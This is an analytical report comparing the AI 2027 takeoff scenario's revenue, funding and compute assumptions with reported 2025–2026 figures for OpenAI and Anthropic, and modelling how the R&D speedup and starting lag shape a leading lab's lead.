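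In CitriniResearch's scenario, AI companies keep growing even though the economy is weak. To explain why, it gives the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples, but its total costs fall by $15 million. If the company had $120 million in revenue, it could lose an eighth of its sales and still make the same profit as before. A weak economy can therefore increase spending on AI for some time.

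The memo is less convincing about how much AI companies would earn. In its example, a company saves $30 million through layoffs and spends an extra $15 million on AI. But the memo also says that an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year. At that salary, saving $30 million means laying off 167 people, and agents to replace them would cost only about $400,000 a year. AI companies might sell at either price, but the higher figure is nearly forty times the lower, and only the higher one would pay for much compute.

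The supply of capital is another weak point. In the memo, the largest cloud companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion on datacentres every quarter during a recession and a credit crisis. Several of these companies pay for their datacentres partly with revenue from advertising and online shopping, which would fall if consumers stopped spending. The crisis could therefore reduce spending on AI datacentres even if demand for AI stayed strong.

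Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, rejected the memo's whole argument and countered that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But even if the memo is right, the crisis it describes would be a disaster for workers and most investors without necessarily delaying a takeoff.

### Which reversals would stop a takeoff

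The only scenario that comes close to stopping a takeoff is the ending of "Plateau" in which FrontierAI's last model disappoints. The remaining investors leave in that ending, after AI has failed to improve much. A crash while AI was still improving would more likely delay a takeoff than stop it. In "Slow Burn", AI speeds up AI research by 2030 without fully automating it, and the British authors warn that a later breakthrough could catch institutions off guard. A chip shortage would also delay a takeoff, as would companies that preferred profits to research.

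In these scenarios, cheap competition mainly stops any one company from dominating. In L Rudolf L's scenario, companies struggle to charge for their best models, but AI research still accelerates at several of them. "Open Frontier" combines cheap models with slower progress, but progress slows because a conflict disrupts the supply of chips, not because the leading developers lose revenue. CFG's "Take-off" also has no single winner, because the Chinese government gives a rival compute that it could not have bought with its sales revenue. In CitriniResearch's scenario, consumer spending collapses, but the takeoff continues unless the collapse cuts off the money for datacentres. The gains go to AI companies and owners of compute in general.

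## What OpenAI and Anthropic earned and spent in 2025 and 2026

So far, real customers and investors have behaved more like those in *AI 2027* than those in the scenarios where sales disappoint. Between the start of 2025 and autumn 2026, OpenAI's revenue run rate grew about eightfold, while Anthropic's grew about 80-fold and overtook it. Each company also raised more from investors in 2026 than OpenBrain needs for 2026 and 2027 combined.

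The table gives run rates at the dates shown, and revenue for the quarter that ended in that month.

| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI quarterly revenue | Anthropic quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $6B | $1B | – | – |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | $0.4B |
| June 2025 | – | – | – | $0.8B |
| August 2025 | $13B | – | – | – |
| September 2025 | – | – | – | $1.4B |
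| December 2025 | $20B | $9B | – | $2.0B |
| Early spring 2026 | Just over $25B | $19B–$20B | – | – |
| End of March 2026 | – | $30B | – | $4.7B |
| Late May 2026 | – | $47B | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | – | $11.6B |
| End of July 2026 | – | $65B | – | – |
| August 2026 | Over $40B | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | $50B | $71B | $10B | $17.0B |
| End of October 2026 | – | $81B | – | – |
| End of November 2026 | About $50B | – | – | – |

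Most of the figures for Anthropic's quarterly revenue come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported $787 million for the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting that from the first-half 2025 total in Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) leaves about $0.4 billion for the first quarter. The $47 billion run rate for May comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

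OpenAI has no such filing, because it doesn't plan to go public until 2027. Its revenue figure of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The November run rate comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December.

Anthropic calculates its run rate from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Nobody outside the company has verified the data, but the quarterly accounts support it. Third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, between the run rates for the end of July and the end of September.

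### Counting sales through cloud partners

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. In October the reported figure fell to $50 billion, although OpenAI hadn't lost any customers. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the difference to sales through partners such as cloud companies. Anthropic counts these sales in full, but OpenAI often doesn't.

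If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 in revenue, while OpenAI may record only $70. Either company keeps $70, and both methods comply with American accounting rules. According to an accounting professor whom Mills cites, the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

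OpenAI produced the $70 billion figure because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's. It is still better for that comparison, but $50 billion better indicates how much OpenAI has to spend.

With partner sales counted in full, the two companies had nearly equal run rates in September. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, which puts it at $71 billion at the end of September, compared with OpenAI's $70 billion.

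Anthropic was probably well ahead by OpenAI's method. Its $71 billion would fall to $50 billion only if partners kept 30 percent of all its revenue, including revenue from direct sales. If half of its sales went through partners, they would have to keep about 59 percent of the revenue from those sales to produce the same drop. By the end of October, Anthropic was probably ahead by either method, since OpenAI's reported run rate had barely changed.

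### The change of leader

OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025, almost three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. It also had more computing power. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's datacentre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's.

Anthropic's reported run rate passed OpenAI's in about March 2026. If partner sales added as much to OpenAI's figure then as they did in September, OpenAI's run rate in early spring would have been about $35 billion by Anthropic's method, and Anthropic would have passed it in April or May. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 70 percent higher than OpenAI's reported revenue, and about 20 percent higher after the same adjustment.

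Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. The filing gives a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that these customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the year to the third quarter, so if the retention figure covers all customers, those who were already buying a year earlier provided nearly three quarters of current sales. This fits the success of coding agents, which can use far more tokens without the customer hiring more programmers.

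But customers who increase their spending that quickly can also move it elsewhere. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. Anthropic's five largest customers provided roughly $8 billion, about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, so a few purchasing decisions could noticeably change its growth.

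The third quarter may be an example. Anthropic's run rate rose by only 9 percent in August and September combined, while OpenAI's was rising quickly. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to people disliking Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that usage drops in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. In October, Anthropic's run rate grew by 14 percent while OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion.

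OpenAI lost its lead in sales within months, despite having more compute. Under Anthropic's accounting method, it had nearly caught up by September, but then it fell further behind. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain stays ahead throughout.

### AI 2027's forecasts so far

The leading company's sales have been close to OpenBrain's in 2025 and above them in 2026, while its valuation has fallen short.

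| | OpenBrain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $14B | $13.1B | $4.6B |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $18B | $20B | $9B |
| Revenue, 2026 | $35B–$45B | About $35B | $53B–$55B |
| Run rate, late 2026 | $50B–$55B | About $50B | $81B |
| Valuation, 2026 | $2.5T | $852B in March | $1.5T in November |

The 2026 revenues for OpenAI and Anthropic are estimates. OpenAI's run rates suggest that it earned about $13 billion in the first half of the year. It earned another $10 billion in the third quarter and would earn $12.5 billion in the fourth at a steady run rate of $50 billion. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months. It will earn about $20 billion in the fourth quarter if sales stay at their October level, or $21.5 billion if its run rate keeps rising by $10 billion a month.

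Anthropic now leads in sales, so it is the right company to compare with OpenBrain in 2026. Its revenue will be well above both of *AI 2027*'s figures for the year, and OpenAI's will probably match the lower one. Together, the two companies will earn almost $90 billion, about twice Dean's forecast for OpenBrain. The scenario underestimated how much customers would spend on AI, but it also assumed the largest company would face less competition for that money.

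The AI Futures Project first graded the scenario in early 2026. It measured progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, with 100 percent meaning exactly on schedule. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at a run rate of about $20 billion compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Valuation was behind, since OpenAI reached $500 billion in October 2025 and the scenario's leading company had reached it in June. The speedup of AI research was also behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario.

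Overall, progress was roughly 65 percent as fast as in the story, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which it considered less central. At 65 percent of the story's pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and research staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

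In August 2026 the forecasters raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, since they dropped older predictions about benchmarks and compute. The benchmark predictions had included one of the scenario's clearest misses, that the best model would score 85 percent on a coding test in mid-2025. It scored 74.5 percent. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

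The pace of real AI research may also be approaching the pace in the story. In its November filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. The warning includes no speed to compare with OpenBrain's.

OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months is further from reality, since the first grading put the real lead at zero to two months. A reader pointed out that the forecasters hadn't said which company they meant, and argued that naming a leader no longer made sense because different companies were ahead in different areas.

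Valuations still trailed the scenario's in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That was 60 percent of OpenBrain's valuation, even though Anthropic's run rate was almost 50 percent higher than OpenBrain's $55 billion. Investors paid about 19 times Anthropic's run rate, compared with 45 times for OpenBrain. The shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

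A company with a lower valuation must sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. OpenBrain would have to sell about 3 percent of itself to raise $80 billion, while Anthropic had to sell just over 5 percent. That is still a small share, so lower valuations have not stopped the leading real companies from raising what OpenBrain would need.

### How OpenAI paid for its compute

Investors paid for much of OpenAI's compute. In 2025 the company had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to audited figures summarised by Cape Fear Advisors. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

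The loss was much larger than OpenAI had told investors to expect. Documents from the summer of 2025 projected spending of about $22 billion on sales of $13 billion (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). The sales forecast was almost exactly right. The projected and actual spending figures may not cover the same costs, because audited accounts include non-cash costs, such as pay in shares, that companies often leave out of plans for investors.

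OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. It therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $2.60 in 2025. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, since adjusted figures usually leave out some costs. OpenAI lost about half as much in those three months as in all of 2025.

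Dean forecast that OpenAI would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, and it spent $16.3 billion. OpenAI's ratio of compute spending to revenue was therefore 1.25, slightly higher than OpenBrain's 1.14. OpenBrain's ratio falls to 0.89 in 2026 in the story, but OpenAI's seems to have risen. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. With revenue of about $35 billion, the ratio would be roughly 1.4.

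OpenAI could afford this because it raised $122 billion in March 2026 at an $852 billion valuation, according to Your AI Reference (2026). It gave up about 14 percent of the company in return. The money would cover 11 quarters of losses as large as the third quarter's, but OpenAI's spending will probably keep growing because of its commitments to buy compute.

### How Anthropic paid for its compute

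Anthropic's revenue in 2026 has covered all of its compute costs and most of its other costs. The table uses the expenses in Anthropic's filing, which include compute both for serving customers and for research.

| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7B | $11.6B | $17.0B |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4B | $5.6B | $9.9B |
| Compute-to-revenue ratio | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
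| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7B | $1.0B | –$0.6B |

In the first nine months of 2025 the ratio was 1.72, so Anthropic went from relying heavily on investors to covering its compute from sales in about a year. In the second quarter it spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, less than the company's projection of 56 cents reported by Quartz (2026).

Expensive short-term compute pushed the ratio up again in the third quarter. Anthropic also had a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but over $94 billion of that was a non-cash loss from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing.

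Anthropic's accounting method makes its ratio somewhat lower than it would be under OpenAI's. If partners kept a fifth of all Anthropic's revenue, subtracting their share would raise the ratio for the first nine months from 0.57 to 0.71, still well below OpenAI's. The two companies' combined ratio for 2026 should be about 0.9, almost the same as OpenBrain's, but OpenAI relies much more on investors than OpenBrain does, and Anthropic much less.

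The two companies' finances diverged more than either had expected. The 2025 projections in Smith were that OpenAI would burn cash equal to 57 percent of its revenue in 2026, and Anthropic about a third. Anthropic didn't expect to break even until 2028, but its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That figure excludes money spent building datacentres and buying equipment.

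Anthropic still raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May. Its public share sale in November, the largest on record, raised another $81 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, based on the share numbers in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). Before the public sale, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Investors' money has therefore paid for very little of its compute.

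Revenue matters more for future compute. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. If its sales leveled off at $81 billion a year, that $70.7 billion alone would equal 87 percent of annual sales.

Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and proceeds from the share sale total about $211 billion, enough for three years of payments at next year's level. Ortutay's expectation that the company will run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more therefore seems too pessimistic for the next year. The danger is greater later in the decade, because Anthropic has to pay about $452 billion by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year, which is more than its current run rate.

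### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The estimate is a range because it is uncertain how many of the world's chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which 16 million were in use if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two.

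OpenBrain has 1.6 million H100e at that point, or 9 percent of the world's stock. OpenAI's share would be 8.5 percent if every chip sold were counted, though it looks larger. Dean's forecast was therefore very close, at least for the company with the most revenue at the time.

It's less clear that OpenAI had the most compute. Google owned about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI guesses that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, used slightly less than half of those in operation, which could be more or less than OpenAI had. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000.

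Anthropic's sales have helped it catch up in compute. In 2026 it agreed to rent a whole xAI datacentre, Colossus 1, and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, so the company now ahead in revenue may have no advantage in compute.

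Epoch AI expected both companies' compute to grow about fourfold in 2026 and the world's about threefold. That would raise their combined share of the world's compute from 15–20 percent at the end of 2025 to 20–27 percent a year later. The growth has been more expensive than Dean expected. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent by May 2026, while in Dean's main series the cost of an H100e falls by more than a third that year. More efficient chips would offset some of the difference.

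### A lasting trend or a one-time surge

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic separately exaggerates how unusual their growth is, because some of Anthropic's sales came at OpenAI's expense. You and Bye therefore combine the two. On their figures, the companies' total run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Growth sped up as the companies got larger, whereas it normally slows.

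You and Bye offer two interpretations of this. One is that coding agents became good enough for serious work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, causing a surge that will soon fade. ChatGPT caused a similar surge. OpenAI had earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from GPT-3, then ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue run rate to $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024.

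The other reading is that AI won't mature like earlier technologies because it is on its way to automating the whole economy. Each improvement would open up new kinds of work, such as large software projects or office work outside programming, and start its own wave of adoption. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but they use it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy.

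Figures since August fit the first reading somewhat better. The combined run rate reached about $131 billion by the end of October, up 25 percent in about three months, much slower growth than earlier in 2026. But three months is a short time, and Anthropic's strong October came before its newest models went on sale. If those models lead customers to give AI new kinds of work, the second reading will look much better.

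*AI 2027*'s revenue forecast could be right even if the second reading is wrong. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing at its recent 7.6 percent a month until the end of 2027, its revenue that year would be about $150 billion, slightly more than OpenBrain's $140 billion. Growth of just under 7 percent a month would be enough to match OpenBrain.

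## Which assumptions produce the leader's growing lead

The scenarios differ most in how many companies sell AI and who pays for the compute. In the table, a dash means the scenario gives no figure or clear description.

| Scenario | Revenue growth | Market share | Source of capital | Compute-to-revenue ratio | Share kept for research | Followers' lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | About threefold a year | Largest seller, no figure | Sales, investors and owners of rented chips | 1.14 in 2025, 0.71 in 2027 | 68% in 2025, 83% in late 2027 | 3–9 months |
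| Situational Awareness | Fourfold a year | Several technology giants | Older businesses and bonds | Can exceed 1 | – | – |
| CFG's "Take-off" | Demand exceeds supply | Two leading developers | Investors, and a Chinese technology company | – | Leader withholds its newest model | 2 months |
| CFG's "Plateau" | Demand keeps rising | FrontierAI leads | Investors, until they lose interest | – | Falls as companies turn to selling | 4 months in one ending |
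| "Transformation Economy" | Strong | Two US companies | – | – | – | 18 months for open models |
| "Open Frontier" | Weak because of low prices | Many sellers | – | – | – | – |
| L Rudolf L | OpenAI aims for $1T a year in 2029 | Companies split into different businesses | Google uses its older businesses | – | – | – |
| AI 2040 | – | Dozens of companies | – | – | Governments restrict research | Short, because research is public |

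AI 2027 uses Dean's figure for the share kept for research, which includes training, data generation, experiments and AI researchers. Rapid revenue growth appears in scenarios with one, two and several leaders, so it probably doesn't determine how far ahead the leader gets.

### Two companies with tripling sales

The hypothetical company from the start of this reference has $20 billion in revenue, $15 billion from investors and 2 million H100e for research. Suppose it has a rival half its size in every respect. If both companies triple their revenue and investor funding, and chip prices stay the same, the leader still has twice as much research compute. Its revenue also stays at twice the rival's, although the gap grows from $10 billion to $30 billion, which can look like a growing lead.

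Faster growth shortens the time by which the rival trails the leader. If both companies' compute triples every year, the rival reaches the leader's present amount in about seven and a half months, compared with less than four months if both grow tenfold a year.

The last four rows below start from the tripled figures and give the leader one advantage at a time.

| | Leader's research compute | Rival's research compute | Ratio |
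|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 2M | 1M | 2.0 |
| Both triple | 6M | 3M | 2.0 |
| Leader takes $10B of the rival's sales | 6.25M | 2.75M | 2.3 |
| Leader raises another $20B | 8M | 3M | 2.7 |
| Leader moves 1M H100e from customers to research | 7M | 3M | 2.3 |
| Leader gets 50% more research from each chip | Equivalent to 9M | 3M | 3.0 |

Taking sales from the rival has a small direct effect, because serving customers uses up most of the revenue. The effect is much larger if investors also move their money to the leader. If outside capital shifted in proportion to sales, the leader would have 7 million H100e for research and the rival 2 million, a ratio of 3.5. Moving chips from serving customers to research helps only until the lost sales reduce the compute budget.

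Better AI can repeatedly produce the same gain in research per chip, so the ratio can keep growing without any further change in sales or funding.

### The multiplier and the followers' lag

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain ends 2027 with 20 percent of the world's compute and Google with 16 percent, a ratio of only 1.25. OpenBrain gains ground, since Dean gives Google slightly more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2024, but the ratio of OpenBrain's compute to Google's rises by only 50 percent in three years.

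OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, and Dean's averages for the four quarters of 2027 are 4, 10, 50 and 2,000. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which is sceptical of a rapid takeoff, describes the scenario's core idea as a similar acceleration, from 2 to 100 times normal speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain how the multiplier produces a takeoff. They divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones:

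- A superhuman coder does the best human coder's work faster and cheaply.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher.
- Superintelligence is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

They then estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, without AI help or more training compute. Their central estimates are 4, 19 and 95 years. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* points out that these add up to well over a century. OpenBrain completes this research in nine months because its AI speeds up the work. At 250 to 2,000 times normal speed, for example, the last 95 years of research take between two and a half weeks and four and a half months.

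Because the followers lag behind OpenBrain, this acceleration makes OpenBrain's lead grow. The next table uses the scenario's dates and assumes that each follower takes the same path as OpenBrain, one or six months later.

| Month in 2027 | OpenBrain | Follower one month behind | Follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Superhuman coder | No milestone yet | No milestone yet |
| August | Superhuman AI researcher | Superhuman coder | No milestone yet |
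| November | Superintelligent AI researcher | Superhuman AI researcher | Superhuman coder |
| December | Superintelligence | Superintelligent AI researcher | Superhuman coder |

The follower that starts six months behind is still six months behind in December, but it is now three milestones behind instead of one. Without a lag, both companies would reach each milestone together, however high the multiplier went. The multiplier and the lag therefore produce most of the lead. Revenue mainly determines how many chips the companies have for training and experiments. If revenue grew more slowly at every company, the takeoff might come later, but the order of the companies would not necessarily change.

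In December, the follower that started six months behind has a multiplier of about 10, while OpenBrain's is 2,000. Comparing the multipliers directly would exaggerate the gap because OpenBrain's remaining problems are much harder.

### Revenue can buy an early start

The best argument for giving revenue a larger role is that a company with higher sales can afford a large training run earlier, so its model starts speeding up research while its rivals are still waiting for chips.

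The numbers fit this argument. At Dean's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, a lag of three to nine months would correspond to the leader having 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute as its followers. Dean gives Anthropic 11 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2027, which puts it about six months behind OpenBrain. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland said that OpenAI was ahead when the team began writing the scenario, mostly because it had a head start in using much more compute.

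In *AI 2027*, compute also matters later in the takeoff. In August 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses half as fast, mainly because of that deficit. DeepCent lags even though it has already stolen Agent-2, so access to a strong model doesn't make up for having fewer chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) presents a mathematical model with both the revenue loop and the direct loop from better AI to faster research. Progress accelerates without further outside help if their combined strength is greater than 1. For instance, if the direct loop had a strength of 0.7 and the revenue loop added 0.4, progress would accelerate even though neither loop would be enough alone.

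Most of OpenBrain's revenue arrives too late to give it an early start. It has a superhuman coder by March 2027, so it has to pay for that system's compute mainly with the $59 billion it earns in 2025 and 2026 and with outside funding.

Google also weakens the argument, because its compute doesn't depend on selling agents. At Dean's growth rate, its 16 percent share puts it only a little over two months behind OpenBrain. So revenue can help a company reach the multiplier first only if it gives the company more compute than its rivals, and rivals can pay for compute in other ways.

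### How strongly research depends on compute

A richer company gains little from buying more chips if AI researchers can make up for a shortage of them. But if every new idea needs a large experiment, extra AI researchers soon have nothing to do, and the company with more compute wins.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Labour can replace compute fairly well if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research speed, however much labour a company adds. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies this idea to AI research and plots the ceiling for an example elasticity of about 0.83.

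*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimate is based on how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The paper's simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. When the model also accounted for experiments needing more compute as the best models grow, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that labour couldn't replace compute at all.

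The table shows how much this disagreement matters when a company gets 100 times as much research labour, assuming labour and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with the same compute | Research speed with half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 34 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 3.6 times |
| 0 | No increase | Half of normal |

A company that lost half its chips would barely slow down at the highest elasticity, but would lose half its speed at an elasticity of zero.

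Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap is large enough to matter. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could make their estimate of zero badly wrong.

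Other evidence suggests that compute matters a lot. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research finding that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few changes that work better at larger scales. A company with few chips could easily miss such changes or fail to recognise their value.

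Kokotajlo and Lifland include a strong bottleneck in their own forecast. They expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster but research only about five times faster, since researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for results. That is close to the middle row of the table. Even a fivefold gain may be too high, because if faster coding were the only improvement, coding would have to take up about 81 percent of research time to produce it.

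In Lifland's later model, better research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, is a possible way around the bottleneck because it makes each experiment more valuable. In the AXRP interview, he recalled that unlimited coding labour might speed up research about 15-fold before a shortage of experiments stopped further gains. Better taste could go further, but it's still unclear how far. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of when AI labour can replace human researchers, leaves bottlenecks in training and experimental compute to future work.

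### Three changes to the story

A simple calculation can test whether OpenBrain's lead depends on its revenue. In January 2027 OpenBrain is 12 months from superintelligence. Google, the follower, is six months behind, so it would need 18 months at OpenBrain's speed. The calculation treats each company's speed as proportional to its research compute, which is roughly true of DeepCent in the story. Google has 80 percent as much research compute as OpenBrain, so it needs 18 ÷ 0.8 = 22.5 months and finishes 10.5 months after OpenBrain. Six months of that lead come from the starting lag and 4.5 from OpenBrain's extra compute.

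The last column repeats the calculation with a starting lag of one month, which is in the middle of the range AI Futures Project estimates for the real companies in early 2026. A minus sign means that Google finishes first.

| Change | OpenBrain's research compute | Lead, six-month lag | Lead, one-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.5 months | 4.3 months |
| Revenue halved, investors replace half the lost compute budget | 80% | 7.5 months | 1.3 months |
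| Revenue halved, investors replace none of it | 50% | –1.5 months | –7.8 months |
| Investors leave OpenBrain | 100% | 10.5 months | 4.3 months |
| Investors also stop funding rented chips | 65% | 4.1 months | –2.2 months |
| Google matches OpenBrain's compute | 100% | 6 months | 1 month |
| Google has 1.5 times OpenBrain's compute | 100% | 0 months | –3.3 months |

If OpenBrain's revenue is halved, it earns $70 billion in 2027 and needs half as many chips to serve customers. If investors make up the difference, its lead doesn't change. Otherwise, its compute budget falls from $100 billion to $50 billion, its research compute halves, and Google narrowly overtakes it. If revenue halved because of price competition, OpenBrain would still have to serve just as much usage, and its research compute would fall by 60 percent.

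OpenBrain needs outside capital in 2026 and 2027 only because it builds its own datacentres. If it rented all its compute, its revenue would cover its costs over the two years, although it would need savings or credit to cover a shortfall of about $4 billion in 2026. OpenBrain would therefore keep its lead without outside capital, as long as cloud companies bought the chips it would otherwise have bought.

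If those companies lose their funding too, OpenBrain's lead is much less secure. If its compute stays at the first quarter's 7 million H100e while Google keeps building with its advertising profits, OpenBrain stays ahead if it started with a six-month lead but falls behind if it started with one month.

Google could use its parent's profits to match OpenBrain's 20 million H100e by buying another 4 million. At Dean's 2027 price, they would cost about $60 billion, less than the $75 billion Google announced for AI spending in 2025. OpenBrain's lead would then stay at its original six months instead of growing. To catch up by the time OpenBrain reached superintelligence, Google would need 30 million H100e in total, and the additional chips would cost about $210 billion. If Google started only one month behind, about $85 billion would be enough. A chip shortage could prevent Google from buying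 that many chips at any reasonable price.

*Comments on “AI 2027”* considers Google the likely winner if no takeoff has happened by 2029, because Google has large profits and doesn't have to share revenue with Microsoft. But the critic doubts that even Google could keep up for long. If serving customers cost Google as much per dollar of sales as it costs OpenAI, Google would need at least $1.2 trillion in new revenue to pay for the research spending the critic projects for 2028.

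These results depend heavily on the assumption that research speed is proportional to compute. If research speed rose only with the square root of compute, OpenBrain would finish about three months ahead in the worst revenue case, given its original six-month lead. With a one-month lead, it would still lose. The size of the starting lead therefore matters in nearly every case, while halving revenue makes a difference only if investors refuse to replace the lost money.

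### How plausible each assumption is

These ratings are judgments based on the evidence up to the end of November 2026.

| Assumption in AI 2027 | Plausibility | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue roughly triples each year | High | The leading company's sales are above the scenario's in 2026 |
| One company stays ahead in sales | Low | Anthropic overtook OpenAI within months |
| Outside capital covers any shortfall | High for now | Both companies raised more in 2026 than OpenBrain needs in two years |
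| Compute costs fall relative to revenue | Medium | They fell at Anthropic but probably rose at OpenAI |
| Research gets over 80% of compute while sales triple | Fairly low | OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers in 2025 |
| Rivals start 3–9 months behind | Low | The gap was 0–2 months in early 2026 |
| The multiplier reaches 10 by mid-2027 | Fairly low | Research is speeding up, but probably not that fast |
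| The multiplier reaches 2,000 by the end of 2027 | Very low | It requires every earlier step to happen on time |

Dean deserves credit for the revenue forecast, which many people considered extravagant. The critic was right to question whether one company would dominate sales, but was too pessimistic about funding. In April 2025 the critic argued that OpenAI wouldn't be able to raise even its current amount of money again, but OpenAI raised $122 billion within a year.

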